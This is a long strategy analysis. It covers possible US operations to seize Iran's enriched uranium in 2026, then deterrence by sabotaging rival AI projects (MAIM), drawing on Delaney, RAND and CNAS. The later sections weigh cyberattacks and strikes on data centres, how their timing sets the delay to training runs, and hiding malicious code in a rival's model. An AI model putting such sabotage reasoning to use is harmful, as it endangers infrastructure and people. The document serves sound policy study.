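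| 8 March 2026 | An unnamed source of Axios | "Small special ops raids" |
| 19 March | Brandan Buck of the Cato Institute, a think tank, in Madhani and Kim | More than 1,000 troops at each site |
| 1 April | Former defence officials, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | Hundreds or thousands of troops |
| 12 June | Sources of Bertrand and Cohen | A large ground force, with hundreds of special operators |
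| July | A source of Doornbos and Galvin | Thousands of ground troops, with a small team to fetch the uranium |

Some of these figures are closer than they look, because Iran's uranium is thought to be at three main sites, and more than 1,000 troops at each would mean several thousand in total. The person who spoke of small raids may have been thinking only of the commandos who would enter the tunnels, or wanted the plan to sound modest.

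The force required grows because each need creates another. Troops would need heavy machines to clear the rubble and reach the cylinders. Cargo planes would have to bring the machines, and the planes would need an airstrip, which engineers might have to build. The machines would also need drivers, mechanics and fuel, and everybody would need food and water. They would all stay in one known place within range of Iranian missiles and drones, so a larger force would have to guard them. One former official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that anything beyond a symbolic strike "requires a temporary occupation".

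Trump later put the length of the Iranian operation at two weeks, about 530 times as long as the bin Laden raid. If the defenders had a hypothetical 5 percent chance each day of mounting an attack that did serious damage, the risk would be 51 percent over 14 days (1 − 0.95¹⁴) and 88 percent over six weeks. It could be higher, because the defenders would use the time to bring up more weapons.

Some experts were less pessimistic. Richard Goldberg, who had worked on Iran's weapons programmes at the White House during Trump's first term, thought the operation was feasible if the United States controlled the sky over a wide area. Joseph Votel, a retired general who had led SOCOM and the American command for the Middle East, thought American forces might manage it if they had to fight their way in. But he expected casualties, and thought it would be much better to go in with IAEA staff after a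 ceasefire.

### The operation near Isfahan in April

At the end of March the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump was considering a ground operation to take the uranium. On 1 April The Philadelphia Inquirer added that he had asked the military for a plan and had received a briefing on it within the past week. The White House said that preparing options did not mean he had decided anything.

On 3 April Iran shot down an American F-15E fighter over its south-west. American forces recovered the pilot within hours and the second crew member two days later. For the second rescue, about 100 special operations troops landed at an abandoned airstrip about 50 kilometres south of the city of Isfahan. Two transport planes and four small helicopters did not leave. American officials said the transports had technical faults and that American forces blew them up to keep the equipment from Iran, according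 to Hindustan Times' *Cover ‘to steal enriched uranium’*. Iran's military said it had hit American aircraft and forced them down.

Iran at first said it had "foiled" a rescue. NDTV's *Uranium Heist* points out that its account had changed by the next day. Esmail Baghaei, the foreign ministry's spokesman, said the operation might have been a trick to steal enriched uranium, and noted that the Americans had landed far from where they said the airman was hiding. An unnamed Iranian security official went further in Al Mayadeen English's *Press TV* (2026), a report based on Iranian state television. Without offering documents, he said that the operation had nothing to do with a rescue and that the Americans had chosen the airstrip beforehand as a way into a nuclear site.

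Baghaei had a point about the distance, since the airstrip is roughly 170 kilometres from the wreck of the fighter and much closer to the tunnels. But transport planes cannot land on a mountainside, and helicopters could fly the remaining distance. A stronger objection to the theory that the rescue was a cover story is that the United States could not have arranged for Iran to shoot down a fighter at the right time. A hundred people also could not have dug out a tunnel and emptied it, because the published plans called for a thousand people and excavators. They might have been there to look at something, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

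On 20 June The New York Sun's *The Rescue That Killed the Uranium Mission* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that American operators had been in position earlier in the year to seize the uranium. Unlike Iran's claim, this account allows that the rescue was real and, as the headline suggests, got in the way of another mission. This is possible, since Trump had just seen a plan and commanders often move troops before a president decides. "In position" could also mean waiting at a base outside Iran. But the claim rests on anonymous sources, and the rescue did not end the planning, which continued in May.

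Both governments accept that Iran shot down the fighter and that American forces then landed in southern Isfahan province and lost aircraft there. There is strong evidence that they rescued the airman, and no public evidence that they tried to take uranium or that any went missing. But the press reports of the previous week made Iran's suspicion much easier to believe. Any American landing near Isfahan would have looked like the start of a seizure, whatever its purpose, and such a misreading can widen a war.

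### The pause in May and the June deal

The heaviest fighting died down in April, but Iran still had its uranium. On 19 May General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, left a NATO meeting in Brussels and flew to Florida for an urgent briefing on the plans to seize the uranium. Bertrand and Cohen revealed the trip 24 days later. Their sources said Trump had come close to approving the operation and then paused it.

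Trump had two main reasons, according to the same sources. Advisers warned him that Iran would probably retaliate severely, prolonging the war and damaging the world economy. Iran had already closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the Gulf's oil, and its Houthi allies in Yemen could also close the Bab-al-Mandab strait at the entrance to the Red Sea. He also worried about American casualties. Commanders had rated the risk to the special forces as "High to Extreme", meaning many might die even if the mission succeeded.

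Under the rule s·H > K + e·W, both the direct loss K and the expected loss from a wider war, e·W, were too high for him. The two countries were already at war, but the war could still have widened. Iran was showing some restraint to avoid wrecking the peace talks, and a seizure would have removed that reason for restraint.

On 11 June Trump said that the United States and Iran would soon sign a deal, but the two sides described its terms differently. An American official said Iran had agreed to have its nuclear material destroyed and removed, and would get sanctions relief only afterwards. Iranian state media said that any deal required the immediate release of $24 billion of Iran's frozen money. The deal that Trump signed that month left the uranium for later negotiations, according to The New York Sun.

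With the operation apparently abandoned, Trump gave new details of the plan, according to Al Bawaba's *Two Weeks on the Ground* (2026). He had also begun to play down the need for the operation, saying of the uranium, "Nobody's getting close to it because it's buried under a mountain."

### Mines in the tunnels

The later negotiations stalled, and by late July the New York Post was reporting that special forces were again preparing for a possible seizure. Joseph Rodgers of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Doornbos and Galvin that a military operation was now the most likely way to get rid of the uranium because the talks were making so little progress.

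Iran had also prepared by reinforcing the Isfahan site and putting mines and explosives in the tunnels, according to i24NEWS's *US special forces preparing potential raid to seize Iran’s enriched uranium*, which summarised the Post. The Post credited the detail about the mines to a June CNN report, so the two are not independent sources for it. Iran had also reportedly moved hundreds of centrifuges to Pickaxe Mountain, an underground complex near Natanz that inspectors have never entered. Goldberg thought a raid there would aim to plant explosives and leave, which is much quicker than carrying anything out.

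"There is no element of surprise at the moment," Goldberg said of the possible seizure. Each side knew which sites the other had in mind. The United States could still hide the date and the route, but Iran does not need to know either to use mines. Mines would also threaten Iranian engineers and foreign inspectors if the two governments ever agreed to remove the uranium.

Iran had plenty of warning, apart from press reports, that somebody might come for its remaining uranium, so the reports were not necessarily why it laid the mines. Two bombing campaigns had targeted its nuclear sites, Rubio had made his remark in March, and American forces had landed 50 kilometres from Isfahan in April.

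### Where things stood in November 2026

In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. On 13 November Grossi reported that his agency still could not verify the 440.9 kilograms, or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. He wrote that he could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it from peaceful use. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that in June he had described a "widespread impression" that the stockpile was still near the Isfahan plant.

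The agency was also "increasingly concerned" about the uninspected plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran let the inspectors back in, as Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reports. Iran refused to resume regular monitoring or send the uranium abroad. It argued that it did not have to accept full inspections while the United States was threatening to attack.

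Trump suggested on 12 November that he might not need a deal. Ten days later he called Iran's negotiators "professional tap dancers" and hinted that they had until the new year, according to CBS News' *Iran War Updates*. The American navy was still blockading Iranian ports. World Israel News' *Trump says US can defeat Iran at will* (2026) reports that Iran wanted the blockade lifted, its money released and the fighting stopped before it would hold serious nuclear talks. Qatar and Pakistan were carrying proposals between the two sides.

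On 26 November Trump said that if the United States attacked again, it would hit Pickaxe Mountain. He explained that "we can tell them because they can't do anything about it" (Patnaha, *We would absolutely hit Pickaxe Mountain*).

### Why officials kept talking

Trump's remark would make sense if Iran could do nothing with a warning. That may be roughly true of a bombing raid on a mountain, since Iran has little air defence left and cannot move the mountain, though it could move the centrifuges. But Iran can use a warning of a seizure, as the mines show, which raises the question of why so many people disclosed so much about one.

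Some of the leakers probably wanted to stop the mission. The sources of The Philadelphia Inquirer and of Bertrand and Cohen emphasized casualties, the time it would take and the need for an invasion. An official who thinks a mission is reckless and has lost the argument inside the government has an obvious reason to call a reporter. If that is what happened, the plan was real, and the leaks may have saved lives by making it politically harder to carry out. But they could also have made the mission deadlier if Trump had gone ahead anyway.

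Other disclosures look like pressure on Iran. Rubio and Trump made theirs on the record. In March, while their government was demanding the uranium in a 15-point peace proposal, reports that it might take the uranium by force made the demand more serious. Trump had told advisers to press Iran to hand it over, according to NDTV's summary of a Wall Street Journal story. A state can apply this kind of pressure without intending to attack, as long as the threat is believable. But the threat becomes less believable each week the state doesn't act, and Iran had been hearing this one since March.

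There are also signs that somebody was preparing the American public for such an operation. Polls showed that most Americans opposed sending ground troops. Trump urged people to watch a television programme whose host, Mark Levin, argued for sending "specialized" troops to take the uranium and said the job would not need 300,000 troops. Three sources told Axios much the same in March, and one complained that people were imagining Fallujah, the Iraqi city where American troops fought house to house in 2004. Officials who talk this way expect to need public support, which suggests they take the operation seriously.

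One government can contain people with all of these motives. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saw no point in "telegraphing" how far the United States would go. The on-record remarks were probably mostly meant as pressure, and the detailed accounts of the risks probably came mostly from sceptics. The difference hardly mattered to Iran, because it could not tell a bluff from a plan and mining a tunnel was a sensible response to either.

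### Kazakhstan in 1994

Project Sapphire removed roughly 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan, more than Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, but under very different conditions.

| | Kazakhstan, 1994 | Reported plans for Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Wanted the material gone | Refused to give it up |
| Where it was | In one building, behind a padlock | At several sites, mostly in blocked tunnels |
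| People | 31 specialists | Hundreds or thousands of troops, plus specialists |
| Time | Five or six weeks of packing | Two weeks by Trump's account, up to several months in others |
| Secret from | Thieves, possible buyers and the public | Iran itself |

The Kazakh operation gives a rough check on the two-week figure. Its 31 people worked about 170 person-weeks, or a little over a quarter of a person-week per kilogram. At that rate, Iran's 440.9 kilograms would take about 125 person-weeks, so finishing in two weeks would take about 63 specialists. The former defence official in The Philadelphia Inquirer thought only a few dozen American troops had the training to retrieve nuclear material behind enemy lines. Iran's uranium is already in sealed cylinders, so it might need less packing, but the Americans in Kazakhstan did not have to dig, look for mines or take cover.

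Secrecy was also much easier in 1994. Kazakhstan knew everything about the operation, so the two governments could hide it together and nobody had to deceive the guards. The two governments needed to keep it secret only until transport planes had flown the uranium to the United States, and they announced it that November. In Iran, the Americans would most need to keep an operation secret from the people at the site where the uranium is held.

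The comparison with Kazakhstan, though, makes consent look easier to obtain than it would be from Iran. Kazakhstan had no plans for its uranium, and the United States paid compensation. Iran produced its enriched uranium at great cost, and the stockpile is one of the few things it still has to bargain with.

### Seize it, negotiate or keep watch

The case for seizing Iran's enriched uranium starts from Iran's refusal to give it up. Two wars have probably given Iranian hardliners more reason to want a bomb, and a working plant would need only weeks to enrich the material to weapons grade. Bombing has failed to destroy it. A supporter can reasonably add that negotiators have tried and failed to get it out of Iran since before the war.

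A seizure would be worthwhile only if the attackers found nearly all of the uranium enriched to 60 percent, and it would probably leave behind the 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material. Iran could enrich that to weapons grade too if it rebuilt enough centrifuges. This would take longer, but the attack would give Iran a strong reason to try.

A negotiated removal could reach everything Iran declares, with Iranian engineers showing where the mines are, but it would still be slow. A senior American official admitted in June that nobody had worked out the technical details, and that the team could not just turn up with "a backhoe and a guy with a backpack". Iran might more readily accept diluting the uranium inside the country, since it suggested something similar just before the war. Diluting 440.9 kilograms from 60 percent to 3.67 percent, the limit in the 2015 nuclear deal, would require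 about 8.4 tonnes of natural uranium. Iran would keep the result as reactor fuel. To make a bomb from it, Iran would have to redo roughly a third of the total enrichment work, whereas at 60 percent very little is left to do.

The two governments disagree mostly about who goes first. The United States wants the uranium before it lifts sanctions, and Iran wants money and an end to the blockade before it talks about the uranium. This is Fearon's commitment problem again. Once Iran has given up the material, it has less to bargain with, and it has little reason to trust a promise of peace from a government that has bombed it twice. Shipping the uranium out in stages, with a payment for each, would reduce what either side could lose by trusting the other, but it would also leave part of the stockpile in Iran for longer.

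Watching the uranium where it is is the least demanding option. If Iran has to dig for weeks to reach the cylinders, satellites should detect the work, and American aircraft could block the entrances again. Trump seemed to favour this approach in June, when he said that nobody was getting close to the material. While the tunnels stay shut, it looks better than a seizure, which would open them. The case for sending troops would strengthen if Iran started serious digging and bombs could not stop it.

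Satellites are a poor substitute for inspectors, but the threat of force is helping to keep inspectors out. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the agency's findings as cover for their attacks, and both bombing campaigns did follow critical findings. The State Department added to Iran's distrust in November by offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear work. Iran said the reward could tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi had to promise in writing that his staff would protect confidential information. He has asked for small steps towards normal inspections. Even a few visits would help establish whether some of the cylinders left Isfahan before the bombs closed the tunnels, which cannot be determined by satellite.

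## Threats to disable a rival's AI project

Some strategists expect states to sabotage a rival that gets too far ahead in AI, much as they have sabotaged nuclear programmes. The best-known version of this view, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The paper concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds people in every strategically important field. No state is publicly known to have attacked another's AI project to keep it from reaching superintelligence, so MAIM's supporters and critics have to argue mostly from theory and nuclear history.

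### The argument for MAIM

The argument starts with a country automating AI research before its rivals do. Its AI systems might then improve faster and faster, so that a lead of a few months grew into a very large one. The country could use that lead to gain so much economic and military power that no rival could resist it, which strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. It might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger every other country too. A rival therefore has reason to fear the project whether or not the country keeps control of its AI.

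Promises would not reassure the rival much, because of the commitment problem that Fearon described. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, suggests that the United States could partly address this by writing two requirements into the rules governing its AI's behaviour. The system must not help overthrow foreign governments, and it must block attempts to build a successor without this safeguard. He doubts that the United States would accept such strict limits.

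Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that the rival will attack first. It could begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, if those failed, launch missiles at data centres or their power supply. They consider an AI project relatively easy to sabotage. If the leading country expects an attack, it gains little by racing, and both countries are better off advancing slowly together. They make two separate claims, that states are already in this position and that governments should make it more stable, and a reader can accept either one and reject the other.

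In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) describe the proposal as an analogue of mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. However, a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of a preventive attack.

An example with invented numbers shows when the threat would deter. Suppose that racing ahead and winning is worth 100 to the leading country, advancing together is worth 60, and having its project wrecked is worth 20. If the chance of a successful attack is q, racing is worth

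100(1 − q) + 20q,

which is more than 60 only if q is below one half. So the threat can work without being certain. But suppose the attack merely slows the leader down and it still finishes first, an outcome worth 70. Racing is then the better choice even if the attack is sure to come.

### Delaney's estimate

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the argument into three claims and gives each a probability. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, but notes that the same logic would apply with the roles reversed. It might apply even better to Russia, which cannot otherwise compete in AI.

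| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 percent, but the result is sensitive to small changes. Raising each estimate by ten points would give 39 percent, and lowering each by ten would give 15. Delaney points out that the second and third claims depend on each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard.

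He collected the arguments from the original paper, from critics at RAND, IAPS and other organisations, and from Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's reply to critics. Most of the disagreement concerns four conditions: the rival must detect the project in time, an attack on it must work, both sides must know roughly what would provoke one, and the response must stay limited.

### Seeing a rival's progress

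Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are calculating. A state needs spies or hackers to learn that. Delaney expects China to have both and doubts that American developers could keep them out. He also thinks even a rapid burst of AI progress would probably last months or years, long enough for China to notice. China might find out too late if progress were much faster, and the United States might never gain a decisive advantage if it were much slower.

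A state can also know the details of a rival's project and still misjudge what it will achieve. Predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is much harder than stealing documents about it. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, they could watch the Americans succeed while working on something else. American officials made the opposite mistake in 1964, when they feared a plutonium reactor at Baotou that did not exist.

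*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that AGI may arrive without any single observable event to mark it. It calls for the United States to develop better ways of tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems. It also finds China's interest in AGI hard to gauge. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government, but Chinese developers do not yet treat it as their guiding goal the way many in Silicon Valley do.

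Civilian and military AI are also hard to tell apart. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and visible infrastructure, while businesses and armies often use the same AI. Inspectors checking how a country used AI would have to see its military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree on marks, special hardware or safety procedures that would make military systems recognisable. This might reassure a rival about which systems were weapons, but it would do less to reassure them about a civilian project that might lead to superintelligence, which is the kind of project MAIM mostly addresses.

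Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the main danger is the long, uncertain period before AGI, because states will misjudge each other, and that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed makes developers cut corners on safety and security. Both could be right, because a faster race shortens the period of uncertainty but probably makes developers less willing to show anyone what they are doing.

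### How long an attack would delay a project

Training a large model is one long calculation that can take months. Engineers regularly save its progress so that they can resume after a fault. Suppose an attack destroys half of a project's compute three months into a six-month training run, but the saved progress survives. The remaining three months of work will take six months at half speed, so the project will finish three months late.

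More generally, if a run should take T months, the project has completed a share f of it, and the attack permanently destroys a share L of the compute, the delay is

(1 − f) × T × L ÷ (1 − L).

| Attack three months into a six-month run | Finishes in month | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Half the compute lost, but replaced after two months | 7 | 1 month |
| Half the compute lost for good | 9 | 3 months |
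| Two-thirds of the compute lost for good | 12 | 6 months |
| Half the compute and all saved progress lost | 15 | 9 months |

Delaney's second claim requires a delay of at least six months, so in this example an attacker would have to destroy two-thirds of the compute or reach the saved copies as well. Developers can keep copies in several places, which makes the outcome in the last row the hardest to achieve. A company with several data centres could also move the work to chips that normally serve its customers and lose very little time.

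The delay an attack causes depends as much on its timing as on its size. Permanently losing half the compute delays a six-month training run by six months if it happens on the first day, but by only one month if one month of training is left. An attacker would cause the most delay by striking early, when it has the least evidence that the project is dangerous.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the most advanced American models are months ahead of China's, so a three-month delay is large by comparison. If the lead were six months, a Chinese attack that delayed the Americans by three months would halve the lead, as long as China kept working at full speed and suffered no attack in return. If the lead were a year, the United States would still be nine months ahead and would have a grievance against China. Such comparisons rely mostly on released models, and the project a rival fears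 most may be one that no outsider has tested.

Delaney thinks that sabotage would be fairly effective now because compute is concentrated in a few places. The United States could change this by building hardened underground data centres or by spreading each training run over many sites, but the time and money spent on those defences would help China catch up. He adds that China could carry out an attack without destroying anything, by hiding malicious code in an American model or just claiming to have done so. The Pentagon might then hesitate to use the model for anything important. Such a claim would be easy to make and hard to disprove, though the Americans might ignore it for that same reason.

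The most extreme option on Delaney's list is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which could damage electronics and power grids across the United States and set AI back by years. This would certainly meet the condition that the attack works. But it would also hit hospitals, water supplies and everything else that depends on electricity, so a threat to do it is much less believable than a threat to hack a computer.

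### Where the threshold lies

A country can avoid provoking an attack only if it has some idea of what would provoke one. Nuclear deterrence has the advantage that a nuclear strike is a distinct event, whereas AI projects grow gradually. The usual proposed threshold is the point at which AI research begins to automate itself and progress speeds up as a result, but Delaney calls even this fuzzy. The United States could add compute and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, without China ever seeing a sudden jump that clearly called for action.

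Supporters of MAIM can answer that deterrence often works without a precise line. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do over NATO territory before a NATO country shot it down, yet the risk makes Russia more cautious. They can also say that the attacks would show where the line was. China would begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, so the Americans would learn how seriously it took the matter and still have time to negotiate.

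The comparison with jets is only partly useful. Russia can call back a plane within minutes, and both sides have had decades of incidents to learn from. An AI project is harder to halt quickly because thousands of staff and billions of dollars are committed to it, often by private companies that do not answer to the government's diplomats. Small attacks can persuade a rival to slow down only if it recognises them as warnings, which it will not do if a cyberattack passes for a hardware fault, as Stuxnet did at first.

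Even a victim that recognises the sabotage may misread it. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on, and the United States might take a weak first attack as proof that China was unwilling to do more.

### Keeping the response limited

Delaney's best reason for expecting the United States to back down is that most Americans care about avoiding nuclear war, not about dominating the world with AI. The United States could achieve most of its aims in a world where China also remained powerful. Its leaders might not have to admit they were giving in, because they could say they were slowing down over their own safety worries. This would be easier if China slowed down too. China might well agree to do so if it were frightened enough to attack, and it would very likely provoke retaliation if it sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself.

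However, giving in to sabotage can look weak, and leaders who want to fight may win the argument at home. AI facilities are also closely tied to the wider economy and the armed forces. China might try to stop one training run but unintentionally cut off computing that the Pentagon or American banks relied on. Many of the cadets in Sukin and Hedgecock's experiment chose to escalate after a deadly cyberattack. Losing a training run is less emotive than losing soldiers, but the result gives little support to the idea that victims will always see a cyberattack as minor.

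In the RAND collection, Fearon contends that AGI will not let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or block them all, because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep their controls off any network. Delaney likewise thinks that dozens of Chinese warheads would probably survive even an early superintelligence. If so, China would remain safe from invasion and have less reason to attack American AI, but its warheads would make any attack it did carry out more dangerous for both sides.

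Mueller replies that leaders act on what they believe. If Chinese leaders thought that American AI was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they might attack even if AI could not technically do so. Brundage warns that a state in that position may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first". This weakens Fearon's conclusion more than his reasoning, which could be entirely correct even if no one in Beijing were sure of it.

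Mueller sorts the ways of averting such attacks into three kinds. A country can protect its AI projects so that attacks seem likely to fail, threaten to punish the attacker, or reassure its rivals, for example by being open about its work or sharing technology. Each would weaken MAIM to some extent, because protection makes sabotage less effective, the threat of retaliation makes it riskier, and reassured rivals have less reason to attempt it.

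Supporting MAIM therefore leads to some odd advice. According to Delaney, a government that thinks MAIM is safer than an American race to superintelligence should put data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people. It should stop short of the highest level of computer security, so that rivals could see what the project was doing and could use hackers instead of missiles. It should also draw up war plans for stopping a rival's project, so that leaders have better options if they suddenly decide to act. But few governments would leave their most valuable technology open to foreign hackers, who could copy it as easily as damage it.

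### A threat that cannot be explained

A state that threatens a cyberattack cannot easily prove that it could carry one out without revealing how. Japan had the same difficulty in 1904, when it could not prove its strength to Russia without giving away its plans. A cyberattack usually depends on a flaw or a stolen password that the other side does not know about. If China told the Americans how it could disable a data centre, they would quickly fix the flaw. If it said only that it had a way to do so, they would have to take its word, and a country with no access could make the same claim.

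A state can threaten a missile strike on a data centre and still be able to carry it out, because the data centre cannot move, although the threat gives the owner a reason to buy air defences or build underground. But a missile strike is also the kind of attack most likely to start a war, so the threat is hard to believe. The attacks a rival would be most willing to carry out are generally those it cannot describe without helping the owner prevent them.

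A state could try to prove its ability by carrying out a small cyberattack, but it would probably lose some of its other ways in as a result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has four independent ways into a rival's project and that each has a 40 percent chance of working when needed. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 percent. If the state uses one as a demonstration, the defenders search their systems, which cuts each of the other three to a 20 percent chance. The chance that at least one works falls to 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. The rival now believes the threat, but an attack is much less likely to succeed. The leader in the earlier example, who raced unless the chance of a successful attack was above one half, would still race after this demonstration.

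A cyber threat therefore probably permits no more than a general warning, which a confident leader could easily disregard.

### Preventing a monopoly and preserving one

Either the country that is ahead in AI or the one that is behind could attack the other's project. RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash judge that preventive war over AGI is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to keep a rival from gaining a monopoly.

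Fearon's model gives one reason why this could be true. Suppose that δ is 0.9, the whole stream of benefits is worth 10, and a rival's chance of winning a war is about to rise by 0.3.

| | Attack to prevent a rival's monopoly | Attack to preserve one's own |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's chance of winning now | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Rival's chance of winning later | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Value of fighting now, if war costs c | 5 − c | 8 − c |
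| War costs the attacker would accept | Up to 4 | Up to 7 |

The shift in power is the same size in both columns. But a state that already has AGI expects to win if it fights now, so it would accept a costlier war. It may also expect the war to cost less, since AGI would help it fight. A state that is behind would have to attack a stronger opponent. If the war might turn nuclear, its cost could easily exceed 10, the value of everything at stake, and then neither state would attack.

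The model also suggests a weakness in MAIM. The case for MAIM focuses mostly on the danger just before one country pulls far ahead. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the danger is greater afterwards, when the leader sees others catching up. The leader could then use sabotage to protect the monopoly that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

### Alternatives from RAND

Michael Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, calls MAIM compelling and credits it with starting a necessary debate. But in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* he proposes that the great powers rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. The idea is that a country that can withstand whatever a rival does with AGI has less need to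 stop the rival from getting it.

A government can build much of its resilience openly and alone. Resilience requires no secret access to foreign computers and does not frighten anyone. Its value depends on how powerful the first AGI is. A country can prepare for better cyberattacks and faster weapons development. But if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, then almost by definition no preparation would be enough, and supporters of MAIM think this is the case to plan for.

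Delaney compares MAIM escalating to nuclear war, MAIM producing a negotiated slowdown, and an American race that China does nothing to stop, but he doesn't try to settle which course is best. Someone who expects nuclear war to be catastrophic for centuries will want to avoid any risk of it, while someone who thinks developers have almost no chance of making superintelligence safe without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one. He recommends research on verification whichever view is right, because any agreement to slow down would collapse if each side suspected the other of continuing in secret.

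### The CNAS study of August 2026

Jacob Stokes, a former White House official and the lead author of the CNAS study, looks at the problem mainly from the American side. His study assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is close or already exists. It considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it alone, and both have it. Stokes thinks the United States is ahead but China could make a surprise breakthrough, perhaps helped by its strength in robotics.

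In that event, he writes, the American government should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. The strikes could be preventive, carried out before China had finished building AGI. Officials would have to choose which facilities to attack and with what weapons, while weighing the risk of a general war, according to a South China Morning Post article excerpted on the blog *Quick Luddite Notes*.

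The study's summary lists nine recommendations, and striking China is not one of them.

| Measure | How the study treats it |
|---|---|
| Strikes on Chinese data centres | An option to consider if China is about to get AGI first |
| Intervention in general | Recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene |
| Copying the technology | Recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal it if China gets it first |
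| Monitoring | Recommends tracking inputs and performance thresholds |
| Diplomacy | Recommends channels with allies and with China that cover AGI |

The study also recommends keeping American technology out of Chinese AI and softening AGI's effects on society. It argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because its owner would still have to find uses for it that were worth the cost. This is a reason to fear a Chinese AGI less, which weakens the case for strikes.

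Stealing the technology is the less violent of the two recommendations that involve acting against China. It would end a Chinese monopoly without disabling China's copy. Stokes argues that China's alleged theft of American technology would justify the theft "legally and normatively". He concedes that American intelligence agencies have not been organised for that kind of espionage for decades.

### How others read it

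Press accounts soon confused considering strikes with recommending them. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), said that the study suggested strikes and called this a "recommendation" that many people had criticised as reckless. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the database as its official view.

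Careless readers are only partly to blame for the blurring. At an online event a week after the study came out, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. An agency that does this has taken the first step in planning a strike, even if nobody orders one. The American debate over China's bomb also began with requests for studies, and within months the Joint Chiefs had a plan for an air attack.

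William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, objected that the strikes themselves could start a war between two nuclear powers. He said that hitting data centres over what they might do in future would be "the height of recklessness". His objection would apply to nearly any preventive attack, but it is especially strong here because the study itself says AGI may never give China the power the strikes would be meant to deny it.

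The angriest published response came from the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. It said talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism", and that China would not let the "fantasy" succeed. It treated the study as a possible preview of government policy because one of the former officials who founded CNAS, Kurt Campbell, later coordinated Asia policy at the White House.

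The Global Times was right that people move between Washington think tanks and the government, but it was unfair to Stokes. He had said that officials should work backwards from the science of AI to its policy implications, as an earlier generation did with nuclear weapons. The newspaper quoted the end of that sentence and presented it as an admission that he had wanted to influence policy from the start. It also wrote of people who "advocate" strikes, though it reported that Stokes had warned of escalation.

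A state-run newspaper has an interest in making American intentions look bad, so its article is weak evidence of what Chinese officials privately believe. But those officials can read the study too, and like Pakistan's and Iran's generals, they cannot tell from press reports which American plans are serious. They may disperse or bury their data centres as a precaution, which would make sabotage and inspection harder.

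The study does not deter China in return, because a think tank cannot commit the United States to anything and the study's summary names no level of progress that would trigger a strike. An official threat could make that commitment and name a level. The two governments could discuss it privately through the channel for AI talks that Trump and Xi Jinping in May 2026 told their representatives to set up. American officials would first have to decide what the level is, which the exercise that CNAS recommends is meant to determine.

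## AI chips and model weights held abroad

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon's cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, considered this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

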